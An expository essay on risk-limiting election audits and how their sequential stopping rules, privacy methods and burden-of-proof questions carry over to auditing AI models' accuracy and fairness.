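BRAVO and Kaplan-Markov each suit one kind of audit. Stark's SHANGRLA framework reduces contests of many forms to the same question, whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than ½. A rule called an assorter gives each ballot a number. In a contest between A and B, a ballot for A gets 1, a ballot for B gets 0, and any other ballot gets ½, so the average is above ½ exactly when A has more votes than B. If there are several losing candidates, each has its own list.

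For a tax that needs two-thirds of the vote, like the school tax in Marin County, a yes gets ¾, a no gets 0 and an invalid ballot gets ½. If exactly two-thirds of the valid votes are yes, the average is ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so the tax passes if the average is above ½.

Comparison audits can also be reduced to testing an average. At a 10% margin, a ballot that matches its record scores 1/1.9, or about 0.526. A ballot whose record overstates the margin by one vote scores half that, and a ballot whose record overstates it by two votes scores 0. The average over all ballots is again above ½ exactly when the reported winner won. Any sequential test for averages can therefore be used in any of these audits, and the same tests apply to average scores in model audits.

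One sample can also serve several contests without a stricter limit for each. Researchers usually tighten each test when they test many hypotheses, because more tests raise the chance of a false alarm somewhere. Auditors don't need to, because they stop only when the evidence is strong for every winner against every loser. If one reported outcome is wrong, they can stop only if the test for that outcome mistakenly supports it, which has at most a 5% chance. Adding contests can only make stopping harder.

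ALPHA, also by Stark, deals with BRAVO's reliance on the reported result by letting the auditors update their estimate of the true result before each draw. For a contest between A and B, they multiply by 2η for each ballot for A and by 2(1 − η) for each ballot for B, where η is the current estimate of A's true share. If η stays at 0.55, the factors are 1.1 and 0.9, as in BRAVO. The documentation of *rlauxe*, an open-source library for audits, describes the usual choice of η as a weighted average of A's reported share and A's share of the ballots drawn so far.

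In the contest where A has 52% and the machines report 55%, η falls to 0.535 if the first 100 ballots include 52 for A and the reported and sampled shares have equal weight. The next ballot then multiplies the product by 1.07 or 0.93. With these smaller bets, the product grows on average, whereas BRAVO's shrinks. If the true share were known from the start, an audit would need about 3,800 ballots on average. ALPHA needs more because it must estimate the share from the ballots, but it avoids BRAVO's drift towards a needless full count.

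The auditors can change their bets during the audit without losing the guarantee. In a tied contest, 2η and 2(1 − η) average 1 for any η, so every bet is fair. They only have to choose η before they see the ballot it applies to, because choosing it afterward would let them win every bet.

### Bayesian audits

Ronald Rivest, whose hashing method draws the sample, proposed a different stopping rule with Emily Shen in 2012. In a Bayesian audit, the auditors begin with a prior, the probability they assign to each possible result before seeing any ballots. They update it with the sample and estimate the probability that the reported winner lost. Rivest explains that a computer can simulate many plausible versions of the unread ballots, add each to the sample and see who wins. If the reported winner wins almost every time, the audit stops.

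People often mistake a risk limit for the probability that the reported winner lost. The *rlauxe* documentation, for instance, describes a 5% limit as meaning that the outcome is correct "with 95% probability".

A Bayesian audit can stop much sooner. Suppose the prior is flat, so every share for A from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and a sample of 100 ballots splits 60 to 40. The probability that A lost is then about 2%, so an audit with a 5% limit stops. For the same sample and a reported share of 55%, BRAVO's product is 4.5, well below the 20 needed to stop.

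Critics object that this error rate is guaranteed only under the prior. If true results followed the prior, at most 5% of the outcomes that pass would be wrong, but the error rate in a particular contest can be higher. With the flat prior, four ballots for A in a row bring the probability that A lost down to 1/32, or 3.1%, and an auditor who checks after every ballot stops there. In a large contest that A lost by a single vote, though, the first four ballots are all for A about one time in 16, or 6.25%. This chance of wrongly stopping is already above 5%, and later checks increase it. A required minimum sample would rule out this case but not the general problem, because someone stealing an election can choose a narrow margin, whatever probability the prior gives to narrow results.

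Auditors can, however, choose the prior with this in mind. If they put half the weight on an exact tie and half on the reported result, the probability of a tie after any sample is 1/(1 + T), where T is BRAVO's running product. Stopping when that probability falls to 1/21, about 4.8%, is the same as stopping when T reaches 20. The Bayesian audit with this prior is BRAVO, so it has BRAVO's risk limit against every wrong outcome. It also loses the speed of the flat prior, and much of that speed therefore came from assuming that very close contests are rare.

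Rivest's main argument for the Bayesian approach is that it works with any rule that turns votes into winners, including ranked-choice voting, and easily handles contests that cross counties with different equipment. An official auditing such a contest may prefer it, but should not announce its limit as a risk limit unless the prior supports the claim.

### Colorado's results

Colorado uses the standard stopping rule. Counties keep drawing ballots until they meet the risk limit for the chosen contests or have counted every ballot by hand, according to Verified Voting, a non-profit that follows election technology. In 2017, some counties used ballot polling because their equipment could not export records, and the audits covered only contests within a single county. All participating counties now run comparison audits, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)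 FAQs*, and the 2025 audit included a statewide contest and one contest in each county.

The risk limit is 3%, so 1/P has to reach 33.3 instead of 20. The table compares three counties' reports with the smallest sample the Kaplan-Markov formula allows for a close contest on each county's ballot, assuming γ = 1.03905 and no discrepancies.

| County and election | Ballot cards in the manifest | Diluted margin | Smallest sample by formula | Cards audited |
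|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Paso, June 2022 primary | 150,157 | 1.31% | 555 | 571 |
| Larimer, November 2025 | 191,186 | 3.59% | 202 | 208 |
| Denver, November 2025 | 385,029 | 3.67% | 198 | 213 |

The few extra cards probably come from other contests that share the sample, such as the statewide one. All three counties finished in one round. Larimer County (2025) found no discrepancies. Denver County (2025) and El Paso County (2022) each recorded one discrepancy, in a contest that was not being audited. Boulder County (2025) checked 93 of its 121,584 cards that November.

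The diluted margin is the winner's lead divided by all the cards in the pool, including those on which the contest does not appear. In El Paso, the closest listed contest by this measure was a Republican primary for the state legislature, which the winner took by 4,187 votes to 2,220, about 65% to 35%. Her lead of 1,967 is 1.31% of the county's cards because most voters had a different ballot. If workers could have drawn only from ballots with a vote in that race, about 22 ballots would have been enough. The *rlauxe* documentation recommends using information about which contests each card carries wherever officials have it.

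Reading the ballots is slow even when the sample is small. In Gilpin County in November 2022, six people worked from 9 a.m. through lunchtime to check 61 ballots, according to CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022).

Auditors cause most of the discrepancies. The Colorado Department of State's *2022 Primary Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists every mismatch in that audit, with the state's view of the cause. It has more than 80 entries, from 36 ballots. Over half come from seven ballots for which workers had fetched the wrong sheet, so nearly every contest on it could disagree with the record. In another 22, the audit board entered the wrong choice. Colorado finds ballots by their position in a batch, and Fuller and colleagues note that this method has a small but significant error rate.

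Six entries arose because the machines count a vote that the voter withdrew without marking another candidate. El Paso's one discrepant ballot was of this kind. The department says that no audit has ever found a discrepancy caused by the voting system failing to work as intended, but this claim does not cover withdrawn votes, because a machine that counts one is working as intended. The state assigns the causes itself from images of the ballots and calls its judgments "not definitive".

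Mistakes by the auditors can still lengthen an audit, because the formula treats a mismatch as an error in the machine's record. In November 2022, Kiowa, Lincoln and Routt counties found discrepancies in at least one local race and needed a second round. According to CPR News, the state said then that no audit had ever led to a full count. In the 2024 general election, at least one county probably needed a third round, since the Colorado Department of State's *2024 General Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* draws on a file labelled "Round 3". For November 2025, the department's audit page listed data from only one round, which suggests that no county needed a second.

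Colorado finished the audit of its June 2026 primary on 15 July, two days after the dice roll, and no contest was close enough to require a recount, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026). Boulder County audited 289 ballots and found no discrepancies, as it announced in *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026). Coloradans cast 2,738,648 ballots in the general election of 3 November 2026. The counties' audit supported the reported results, and the state certified them on 27 November, according to KUNC's *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (2026).

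## When a model audit may stop

The running product that election auditors use to decide when to stop also works for a statement such as "this model is at least 95% accurate". Suppose the insurer has committed to its model, and the auditor uses a public seed to draw old insurance claims one at a time from a large pool, each already decided by an independent expert. The auditor starts by assuming that the insurer's statement is false, as an election auditor assumes that the reported winner lost. The hardest false case to rule out is a model whose accuracy is just below 95%.

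### A test of 95% accuracy

The auditor needs a guess at the model's true accuracy in order to set the bets. If the guess is 98%, each item multiplies the product by the item's probability at 98% accuracy divided by its probability at 95%:

0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.0316 for a correct answer, and 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 for a wrong one.

With a 5% risk limit, the insurer passes when the product reaches 20. For a model that is right exactly 95% of the time, the average factor is 0.95 × (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.02/0.05) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1, so the product does not grow on average. Lower accuracy makes the average factor smaller. A model that falls short of the claim therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however long the audit runs.

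If the model has made k mistakes, the number of correct answers it needs is

(ln 20 + 0.9163k) / 0.03109, rounded up,

where 0.03109 is the logarithm of 1.0316 and 0.9163 is how much one wrong answer takes off the product's logarithm. Without mistakes this gives 96.4, so 97 straight correct answers are enough. With one mistake it gives 125.8, so the audit stops after 126 correct answers and one wrong one, 127 items in all. Each further mistake adds about 30 items. If the model really is 98% accurate, the average is about

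ln 20 / (0.98 × 0.03109 − 0.02 × 0.9163) = 2.996 / 0.01214 ≈ 247 items.

Slightly more than half of such audits finish by item 188, and a few long ones pull up the average.

A simpler test would fix the sample at 59 items and require every answer to be right, because a 95% accurate model would pass only 4.8% of the time. But a 98% accurate model would pass only 30% of the time. The running product needs more items when the model makes no mistakes, but a good model can still pass after a few.

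A wrong guess at the true accuracy makes the audit take longer but doesn't affect the risk limit. The table shows the average number of items for several true accuracies, first with bets set for 98% and then with bets set for the true accuracy.

| True accuracy | Bets set for 98% | Bets set for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97 | 59 |
| 99% | about 140 | about 120 |
| 98% | about 247 | about 247 |
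| 97% | about 1,100 | about 610 |
| 96% | passes only about a quarter of the time | about 2,700 |

If the bets assume 98% accuracy, the product tends to shrink when the model's accuracy is below about 96.7%. An insurer with a 96% accurate model will probably never prove its claim this way, even though the claim is true. The auditor can reduce the problem by updating the assumed accuracy from the answers so far, as ALPHA does for vote shares, provided they set each value before checking the item it applies to.

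For the result to hold, the insurer must have fixed the model before the seed appeared and must not have prepared it for the pool. The draws must be random, and either the pool must be much larger than the sample or the auditor must draw with replacement. The expert's decisions must also be right. If the expert independently makes the wrong choice on 2% of claims, a 98% accurate model will agree with the expert only about 96% of the time, and the insurer's statement about its accuracy will usually fail the test even though it is true. The test measures average accuracy over the pool, so a model can pass while doing badly on a small group of claimants.

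### A fixed sample of 10,000 items

The commit-sample-prove procedure of Luck and colleagues uses a fixed sample size instead. With 10,000 items and a two-point margin, the probability of each kind of wrong verdict is below 0.1%. Under these settings, a model that claims 95% accuracy passes if it errs on at most 7% of the sample. A pass certifies an error rate of at most 9%, or at least 91% accuracy.

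The rule is loose because it guarantees that an honest owner whose model is exactly 95% accurate will almost always pass. Such a model may have bad luck in the sample, so the pass mark has to be above 5% errors, which lets slightly worse models pass too. A model with a true error rate of 7% passes about half the time. A model at 8% almost always fails, although the theorem behind the rule guarantees this only above 9%. Under the running product, a model that is exactly 95% accurate almost always fails, so a pass can certify the 95% itself.

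Under the fixed rule, an owner can get a certificate of 95% accuracy by claiming 99%. The model then passes with up to 3% errors in the sample. A 98% accurate model would make about 2% errors on 10,000 items and pass easily, although the theorem guarantees a pass only at 99% accuracy or better.

Comparing 10,000 items with 247 exaggerates the benefit of stopping early, because the two tests have different error limits. If the running product must keep the chance of a wrong pass below 0.1%, it has to reach 1,000 instead of 20, which takes about 570 items on average at 98% accuracy. The figure of 10,000 also comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any error rate but requires more items than necessary when errors are rare. A direct calculation for 5% against 9% errors, with both chances of a wrong verdict at 0.1%, gives a fixed sample of roughly 1,500 items. A running product that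 separates the same two error rates needs about 600 items on average if the model is 95% accurate. Early stopping by itself therefore reduces the sample by a factor of about two and a half here.

Even that saving matters when the owner has to prove every answer in zero knowledge, because the computation required typically grows with the number of items. The toy language model that South and colleagues tested in 2024 needed 2,781 seconds per proof. At that speed, one machine would take about 322 days to produce 10,000 proofs, 48 days for 1,500 and 19 days for 600. Faster provers shorten all three times, and some schemes check many answers together with less computation than checking them one by one, so the saving will not always be proportional to the reduction in items.

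Stopping early reveals a little information that a single proof over the whole sample can hide. With the bets above, anyone who learns that the audit stopped at item 127 knows that the model made exactly one mistake. The owner can reveal less by proving answers in batches of, say, 50. Checking the product only after each batch is still valid because the guarantee holds for any schedule of checks.

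### A risk-limiting audit for hiring tools

*Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* (2025), a Princeton senior thesis, applies the election method to AI auditing. It tests whether a hiring tool satisfies the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 50% of men, it has to advance at least 40% of women.

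The thesis treats the tool as a black box, so the auditor sees its decisions but not its workings. The auditor samples decisions, tests the evidence continuously and asks for more data when the evidence is too weak. The thesis gives one algorithm for two groups and another for several. Both keep a risk limit and stop early for tools that comply.

A scoring rule like those in SHANGRLA can convert a ratio of two rates into an average that an audit can test. For example, the auditor could draw one woman and one man at a time and score each pair 1.125 if the tool selected only the woman, 0.625 if it selected both, 0.5 if it selected neither and 0 if it selected only the man. The average score is above ½ exactly when the women's selection rate is more than four-fifths of the men's. The thesis may use a different construction.

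The experiments used employment data collected for New York City's Local Law 144, which, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), made the city the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, automated hiring and promotion tools have needed a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, with a public report. The thesis reports that its audits detected violations 100% of the time and, with several groups, confirmed that a tool was fair after sampling 66% of the data on average.

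That share is high compared with Colorado, where counties read a few hundred cards out of hundreds of thousands. Small datasets and narrow margins would explain the difference. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 440 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88. The average pair score is 0.525, comparable to a vote of 52.5% to 47.5%. With well-chosen bets, the product would need roughly 1,500 pairs to reach 20, but there are only 1,000. Sampling without replacement helps, but the auditor would still read most of the file. With more groups, each group needs enough evidence of its own.

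A confirmed ratio is also limited evidence about discrimination. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, note that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test for discrimination, and call it crude because it flags some harmless practices and misses some that deserve scrutiny. *Auditing the Audits*, which analyses published Local Law 144 reports, finds that many tools could be in violation once an auditor allows for applicants whose race or gender is unknown. Under the worst-case rule that election audits use for missing ballots, those applicants would count against the tool.

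### Auditors who choose what to test next

The tests so far draw every item from the whole pool. Many developers instead look at a few answers, suspect a weakness, write harder cases around it and stop when they feel they have seen enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a search can test for a failure mode, which the paper defines as a group that makes up at least a set share of all inputs (5% in its experiments) and on which the model scores below a threshold. The search cannot estimate average accuracy, because the auditor is looking for hard cases on purpose.

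The method keeps two running products. For the first, the auditor assumes that no failure mode exists and bets that the model will make mistakes. With an accuracy threshold of 85% and a suspected accuracy of 70% in the weak group, a wrong answer multiplies the product by 0.30/0.15 = 2 and a correct one by 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.82. Five wrong answers in a row take it to 32, past the limit of 20, and the model fails the audit. The auditor may choose each new group based on all earlier answers, because they still place each bet before its item is drawn.

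For the second product, the auditor assumes that the search will settle on a failing group within a budget of m items. This product starts at item m and grows with each correct answer. If the suspected accuracy is now 95%, a correct answer multiplies the product by 0.95/0.85 ≈ 1.12 and a wrong one multiplies it by a third, so 27 correct answers in a row are enough for a pass. If m is 40, the model can't pass before item 66.

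The delay is unavoidable because, as Zhou and colleagues prove, no valid test can pass a sound model before the budget runs out more often than it would wrongly pass a faulty one. Until then, a run of good answers looks the same whether the auditor is about to find a weakness or never will. Running the two products together requires no stricter limit, because their starting assumptions cannot both be true.

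In their first experiment, Zhou and colleagues took 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a model that was weak only in chemistry. They ran 100 audits of each version of the model, with at most 250 items per audit. An auditor who knew where the weakness lay could expose it in 15 to 25 items. Auditors who learned from the answers did much better than auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance. The latter often passed models that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, because the model did pass that audit, but they warn that readers may mistake a pass for proof of a sound model. Their theorem supports treating it as that proof only if the auditor would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and only as the budget grows.

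The second experiment used a real system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. A test of the overall average against the 83% threshold would favour the system. The adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories without seeing their labels and often showed that the system was not reliable in every category.

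An adaptive search can still use a public draw, because the auditor chooses only the group and draws the item within it at random. An auditor could publicly name the next group, then use the next beacon value to pick the item. The auditor would have to name the group before the beacon value is released. Otherwise, a hostile auditor could steer towards items the model gets wrong, and a friendly one towards items it gets right. Zhou and colleagues did not test this extension of the method.

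### Who carries the burden of proof

Suppose the insurer's model decides 192 of 200 claims correctly, or 96%. With bets set for 98%, the product for passing is about 0.26, far below 20. If the auditor instead assumes that the model meets the 95% claim and sets bets for 92%, the product for failing it is about 0.09. The sample doesn't establish whether the claim is true, so the verdict depends on what the auditor assumed at the start.

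| Audit | Starting assumption | If the evidence stays weak |
|---|---|---|
| Running product for 95% accuracy | The model is less than 95% accurate | The model does not pass |
| Fixed sample of Luck and colleagues | Neither; the rule limits both kinds of error | The pass mark decides, and borderline models may get either verdict |
| *Algorithmic Auditing under Data Access Mandates* | Apparently that the tool breaks the four-fifths rule | The auditor asks for more data |
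| First product of Zhou and colleagues | The model has no failure mode | Nobody has shown the model to be faulty |
| Second product of Zhou and colleagues | The auditor will find a failure mode | The model does not pass |

A model audit resembles a risk-limiting audit only if it starts by assuming that the model is inadequate. Searching for faults is still useful, but a search may find none because it was too short. Candès, a Stanford statistician, has worked on fairness tests that separately flag groups for which a model performs badly and certify groups for which it performs adequately. A group may be neither flagged nor certified.

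Outside auditors today usually have to prove a fault. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how users and auditors bear this burden while the company under audit largely decides what data they get. In its simulated fairness audits of two models, one predicting repeat offending and the other health coverage, stripping down or anonymising individual records could make the results much less reliable. A company therefore gains by supplying little data or noisy data when the auditor must prove a fault, but poor data would make the company's own task harder if it had to prove that its model is sound.

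The burden of proof should probably depend on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model for use has good reason to start from doubt, while a journalist who wants to publish an accusation against a company should have to prove it.

### What could replace a full hand count

A full hand count can settle an election because there are finitely many ballots. A model keeps receiving new inputs for as long as anyone uses it, so an auditor can never check them all. A hand count that overturns an outcome also gives the correct one, whereas a failed accuracy audit leaves the owner with the same model and no certificate.

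The nearest substitute is to test the whole committed pool. If the insurer says the model is right on at least 95% of the 1,000 listed claims, the auditor can keep drawing without replacement until the model has 950 right answers or 51 wrong ones, which settles the question without sampling error. But the result covers only the pool. If the model gets 960 right, the insurer's statement about the pool is true, but a model that is right on exactly 95% of future claims would get at least 960 right on 1,000 random claims about 8% of the time. A full test also uses up the pool, because the owner has seen every item.

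Another option is to set a budget of items and fail the claim if it hasn't passed by the end. This cannot raise the chance of a wrong pass, because it only removes later chances to pass, but some true claims will fail. With bets chosen for 98% accuracy and a budget of 500 items, a 98% accurate model passes about 92% of the time and a 97% accurate one only about half the time. The parties have to agree beforehand what the owner may do after a failure. Letting the owner pay for more items is harmless if the product continues from its last value. Resetting it to 1 starts a new attempt, and ten attempts give a model below the claimed accuracy up to a 40% chance of passing.

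A failed audit must also have consequences. Doubt about an election has to end in a decision because an official must take office by a certain date. A model can go without approval until its owner produces better evidence, so the delay falls on the party that made the claim. This works only if customers or a regulator insist on approval. *Null Compliance* reports that student investigators checked 391 employers under New York City's AI hiring law and found 18 audit reports, although employers that don't use the tools the law covers have nothing to post. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

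Deposits can partly replace a regulator. Luck and colleagues describe how *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* handles a private sale. The owner commits to the model, the customer commits to the test set, and both put down a deposit. The customer then reveals the test items. If the owner fails or refuses to prove the promised accuracy, it loses its deposit. Otherwise, the customer pays for the service. When nobody can force a full count, the main danger is that the owner goes silent, and under this arrangement it can't gain by doing so.

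None of this covers what happens after approval. OATH, another scheme that Luck and colleagues review, makes customers' queries part of the audit. The auditor receives commitments to the queries and the model's answers, and can later check that the answers came from the certified model and were fair. The scheme assumes that the owner, the customers and the auditor do not collude.

The burden of proof could reasonably change once the model is approved. The owner would have to prove 95% accuracy to win approval. Afterwards, the auditor would assume that the model still meets the claim, check some live queries, and withdraw approval only if the running product of payoffs from bets on mistakes reached 20. A model that stays at 95% or better would have at most a 5% chance of ever losing its approval. If its accuracy were 92% from the start of the second audit, an auditor betting on 92% would need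 about 370 checked queries on average to detect this. A later decline would take longer to detect, because months of good answers would have shrunk the product almost to zero. Zhou and colleagues address a similar problem in their own search, where the auditor's early bets are often wasted. They divide the gambler's starting dollar among many bets that begin at different times, so that some of the money is left when the mistakes start.

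## Checking the drawn items without exposing ballots, test data or the model

A stopping rule can't be applied until someone reads the drawn ballots or runs the model on the drawn items. Doing this in public is most convincing, but it can expose how a person voted or give a developer the questions for its next audit.

In an audit that compares ballots with the machines' cast-vote records, outsiders need to check that the records add up to the reported result and that the drawn ballots match their records. Publishing every record is the easiest way to allow both checks, but Benaloh, Stark and Teague explain in *VAULT* (2019) that it permits "Italian attacks", in which a voter proves to somebody else how they voted by marking an unusual pattern of choices.

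Someone buying votes for mayoral candidate A can tell each seller to vote for A and fill in the rest of the ballot in a different odd way, then search the published records for those patterns. *SOBA* gives the example of a sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests. There are more than 589,000 ways to fill it in when voting in every contest, and more than 688 million when some contests can be left blank. A precinct has far fewer voters than that, so an odd pattern will almost certainly identify one person. An employer or a relative could use the same method to coerce a vote.

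Ballot images reveal even more, because people fill in the bubbles in recognisable ways. Yet publication can also help expose errors. A project in Humboldt County, California, rescanned the county's ballots and published the images. Its analysis of the November 2008 election showed that the election software had silently dropped the results of a whole batch.

Publishing only a hash of the file, as Georgia did with its manifests in December 2022, would commit officials to the records without exposing them. But outsiders could not add up the votes until officials released the file, and the vote buyer could then search it.

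### Separate records for each contest

*SOBA* lets anyone count the votes without seeing which choices came from the same ballot. In the earlier example of a county with 1,000 ballots, ballot 0712 might have votes for A for mayor, for a school tax and for Diaz for sheriff. Officials split the machine's record of this ballot into three lines, each in a separate file. The line in the mayor file contains "A" and a code, which is the hash of the number 0712 and a secret salt. The lines for the tax and the sheriff have their own salts, so their codes look unrelated. Officials also shuffle the lines in each file, because somebody could reassemble the ballots if all the files were in the same order.

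| File | What one line contains | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| One file per contest | One voter's choice and a code | Everyone |
| Ballot style file | A ballot's identifier and the contests on that ballot | Everyone |
| Lookup file | A code, the ballot identifier behind it and the salt | Officials only |

Before the draw, observers count the votes in each contest file and confirm that the reported winner has the most. They also check that each file has as many lines as there were ballots in that contest, and that no code or ballot identifier appears twice.

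Then the dice pick lines from the ballot style file. If they pick ballot 0712, workers fetch it and officials reveal its three salts. Observers hash 0712 with each salt, look up the resulting codes in the three contest files, and compare the choices listed there with the paper ballot. If a code is missing from its file, they assume the record showed a vote for the reported winner, which is the worst case.

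This rule catches an official who invents extra votes for A. The mayor file must have exactly 1,000 lines, so every invented line replaces a real ballot's line. If that ballot is drawn, officials cannot produce a salt that links it to a line in the file. They also cannot reuse another ballot's line, because each code commits them to one ballot.

With a 10% margin and a 5% risk limit, the method starts with 84 ballots. The audit stops if none has a two-vote overstatement and at most one has a one-vote overstatement. In a county with 100,000 ballots, the draw would expose a particular vote seller's ballot less than 0.1% of the time. A seller who ignored the buyer's instructions could say that the draw had missed the ballot, and the buyer could not tell whether that was true.

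The method can still expose votes. If only three people could vote in a contest and all three chose the same side, the contest file reveals their votes. A full hand count in front of observers exposes every ballot, which *SOBA* accepts in order to correct a wrong outcome. The paper sketches the method and reports no election that had used it.

### Encrypted records

Officials can hide even the separate choices by publishing the records under homomorphic encryption, which lets people add up votes without decrypting them. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* lists this method among the main ways to produce a verifiable tally.

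In a toy example, three voters vote 1, 0 and 1 on a tax, where 1 means yes. An official adds a secret number to each vote, say 417, 806 and 352, and publishes 418, 806 and 353. None of the published numbers reveals a vote. They add up to 1,577 and the secret numbers add up to 1,575, so there were two yes votes. The official has to reveal only the sum of the secret numbers.

Here the official could lie about that sum. Real systems therefore use harder arithmetic, and officials attach a proof that the total is correct. They must also prove that each encrypted vote is a 0 or a 1, since otherwise one line could add fifty votes.

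In an audit that follows *VAULT*, officials publish an encrypted record for each ballot and prove that the records add up to the reported totals. After the dice roll, they open only the records of the drawn ballots, and observers compare these with the paper ballots. The public sees only the totals of the other records, so a vote buyer learns less than they would from the contest files. But checking an encrypted tally takes special software, whereas anyone who can use a spreadsheet can count a contest file.

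Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues argue in *Peel and Vote* that the contest files are too complex to use easily, and that the encrypted records require the public to trust the election office to read the paper correctly. The second criticism seems too strong, because observers would notice a misread ballot when they compared it with its opened record. It does apply to ballots that somebody altered before the audit, since the altered ballot and its record could then agree.

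They also object that the audit needs the office's cooperation to open the records. If the office refuses, the auditors must assume the worst about each unopened record. Refusing therefore cannot help a wrong result pass the audit, but it could force a full hand count of a correct one.

Their alternative is a new kind of ballot. The voter peels off a flap beside the chosen candidate and keeps it. The flap carries an encrypted vote that also appears on a public list. The printer groups the ballots into batches of, say, 100, scattered at random across precincts. Once all of a batch's ballots are on the list, their encryption cancels out, so anyone can compute the batch's total without help from the office. One missing ballot prevents this. If 0.5% of ballots go missing, a batch of 100 is complete with probability 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, and a batch of 200 with probability 37%. Nolan and colleagues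 reach the same percentages using data from past US elections. Officials would have to replace their ballots to use the scheme.

Colorado's audit rule requires none of these methods.

### Checking a test item against a hidden model

In a model audit, the insurer wants to hide its model's weights, and the holder of the test items may want to hide them from the insurer. Suppose an industry body now holds the pool of old claims and has published a salted code for each one, and the seed has picked 250 of them.

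The body could publish the drawn claims, with their salts, and the insurer could prove in zero knowledge how its committed model decides each one, as in the evaluations by South and colleagues. These proofs hide the weights but reveal the general type of network. If the insurer publishes a separate proof for every claim, everyone can see every decision. A competitor could train a copycat model on those decisions, but outsiders could also check them for problems that the insurer had not planned to report, such as lower accuracy for one group of claimants.

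The insurer can hide the decisions by making one more proof, which checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This takes extra computation, and somebody has to review the code that calculates the score.

Proofs for language models are especially slow because these models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and South's system needs a separate proof for each token. The owner can run the model first and then have many machines prove different tokens at once, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work. Proving has become much faster since 2024, and newer systems need hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. At 300 seconds per proof, one machine would need about 21 hours for 250 items if one proof covered a whole answer, or about 87 days if answers were 100 tokens long and every token needed its own proof.

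Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, compare full zero-knowledge proofs with methods that need less computation. They conclude that full proofs are best for audits on demand, where the lighter methods cannot protect both secrecy and correctness as well. An audit of 250 drawn items seems to be this kind of audit. One lighter system, IMMACULATE, proves only a random sample of a service's answers and links the rest with a chain of hashes. It suits a service that answers queries all day better than an audit that has already drawn a small sample. Another, Arc, produces audit receipts from commitments and statistical arguments, up to 10,000 times faster than approaches that commit to data by hashing. Its receipts grow longer as the auditor demands more confidence.

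All these proofs hide the model from the public, but publishing the claims shows them to the insurer. Trusted hardware can hide the claims as well. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's operator cannot read, and can sign a statement of which program is running there. The industry body and the insurer each check that statement, then the industry body sends in the claims and the insurer sends in the weights, both encrypted. The program runs the model on the 250 claims and releases only the score. It should also check the claims and the weights against the codes published before the draw, or either party could substitute different data.

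Peng and colleagues rate the overhead of trusted hardware as low, compared with moderate to high for zero-knowledge proofs. They rate the verifiability of trusted hardware as limited because everyone has to trust the chip's maker and the platform it runs on. A later reader of the result has the chip's signature but no proof that the arithmetic was right.

In multi-party computation, which needs no special hardware, several organisations each hold a part of every number that is meaningless on its own, and they compute on the parts together. For example, they could split the number 7 into 412 and 595, which add up to 1,007, and agree to keep only the last three digits. Adding is easy because each party adds its own parts, but multiplying requires the parties to exchange messages, and a neural network needs billions of multiplications. The secrets are safe as long as the organisations do not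 pool their parts. To catch a party that uses the wrong model, Priveri inserts extra check inputs at random positions, though this check is only probabilistic. Scaramuzza and colleagues give Priveri's running time on Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, as 22.1 seconds.

TRUCE, a benchmarking system that Rajore and colleagues published in 2024, uses trusted hardware or multi-party computation to keep test items private while a model runs on them, but this does not show whether the items are any good. Karamuk and colleagues describe a check in which the holder commits to every item, the auditor picks some positions at random, and the holder opens those items. Because the auditor supplies the randomness, nobody else can tell whether the choice was fair or whether the holder suggested it. A public seed, as in NoCherry, would remove that doubt. Outsiders could then confirm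 that item 712, for example, was due for inspection. If the holder opened it only to the auditor, outsiders would still have to take the auditor's word that it was sound.

The table compares who sees what. In every model audit listed, only the owner sees the weights.

| Arrangement | Who sees the drawn ballots or items | Who sees the rest | What outsiders can recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cast-vote records published | Everyone | Everyone | Totals, draw and comparison with the paper |
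| *SOBA* | Everyone | Officials see whole records; everyone sees single choices | Totals, draw and comparison with the paper |
| *VAULT* | Everyone | Officials | Totals (through a proof), draw and comparison with the paper |
| Items published, answers proved | Everyone, including the model owner | The holder of the items | Draw, right answers and score |
| Trusted hardware, public seed | The holder of the items | The holder of the items | Draw; the score only by trusting the chip |
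| Multi-party computation, public seed | The holder of the items | The holder of the items | Draw; the score only by trusting the organisations |
| Items opened to an auditor who chose them | The holder and the auditor | The holder of the items | Neither the draw nor the items |

### How audits use up test items

Officials can reread the same ballots in a recount. Extra handling makes damage to the paper more likely, but reading a ballot does not change the vote on it. A test item, however, loses much of its value once the model's owner has seen it, because the owner can train the next model on it. If the item is public, every other developer can too. Some developers remove exact copies of test questions from their training data, but Karamuk and colleagues note that this can miss rephrased questions.

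Suppose the industry body's pool has 10,000 claims and each audit publishes 250, about the average number needed to show that a 98% accurate model is at least 95% accurate. If the body retires every published claim, the pool lasts for 40 audits. With monthly audits, one insurer would use it up in three years and four months, and ten insurers would use it up in four months.

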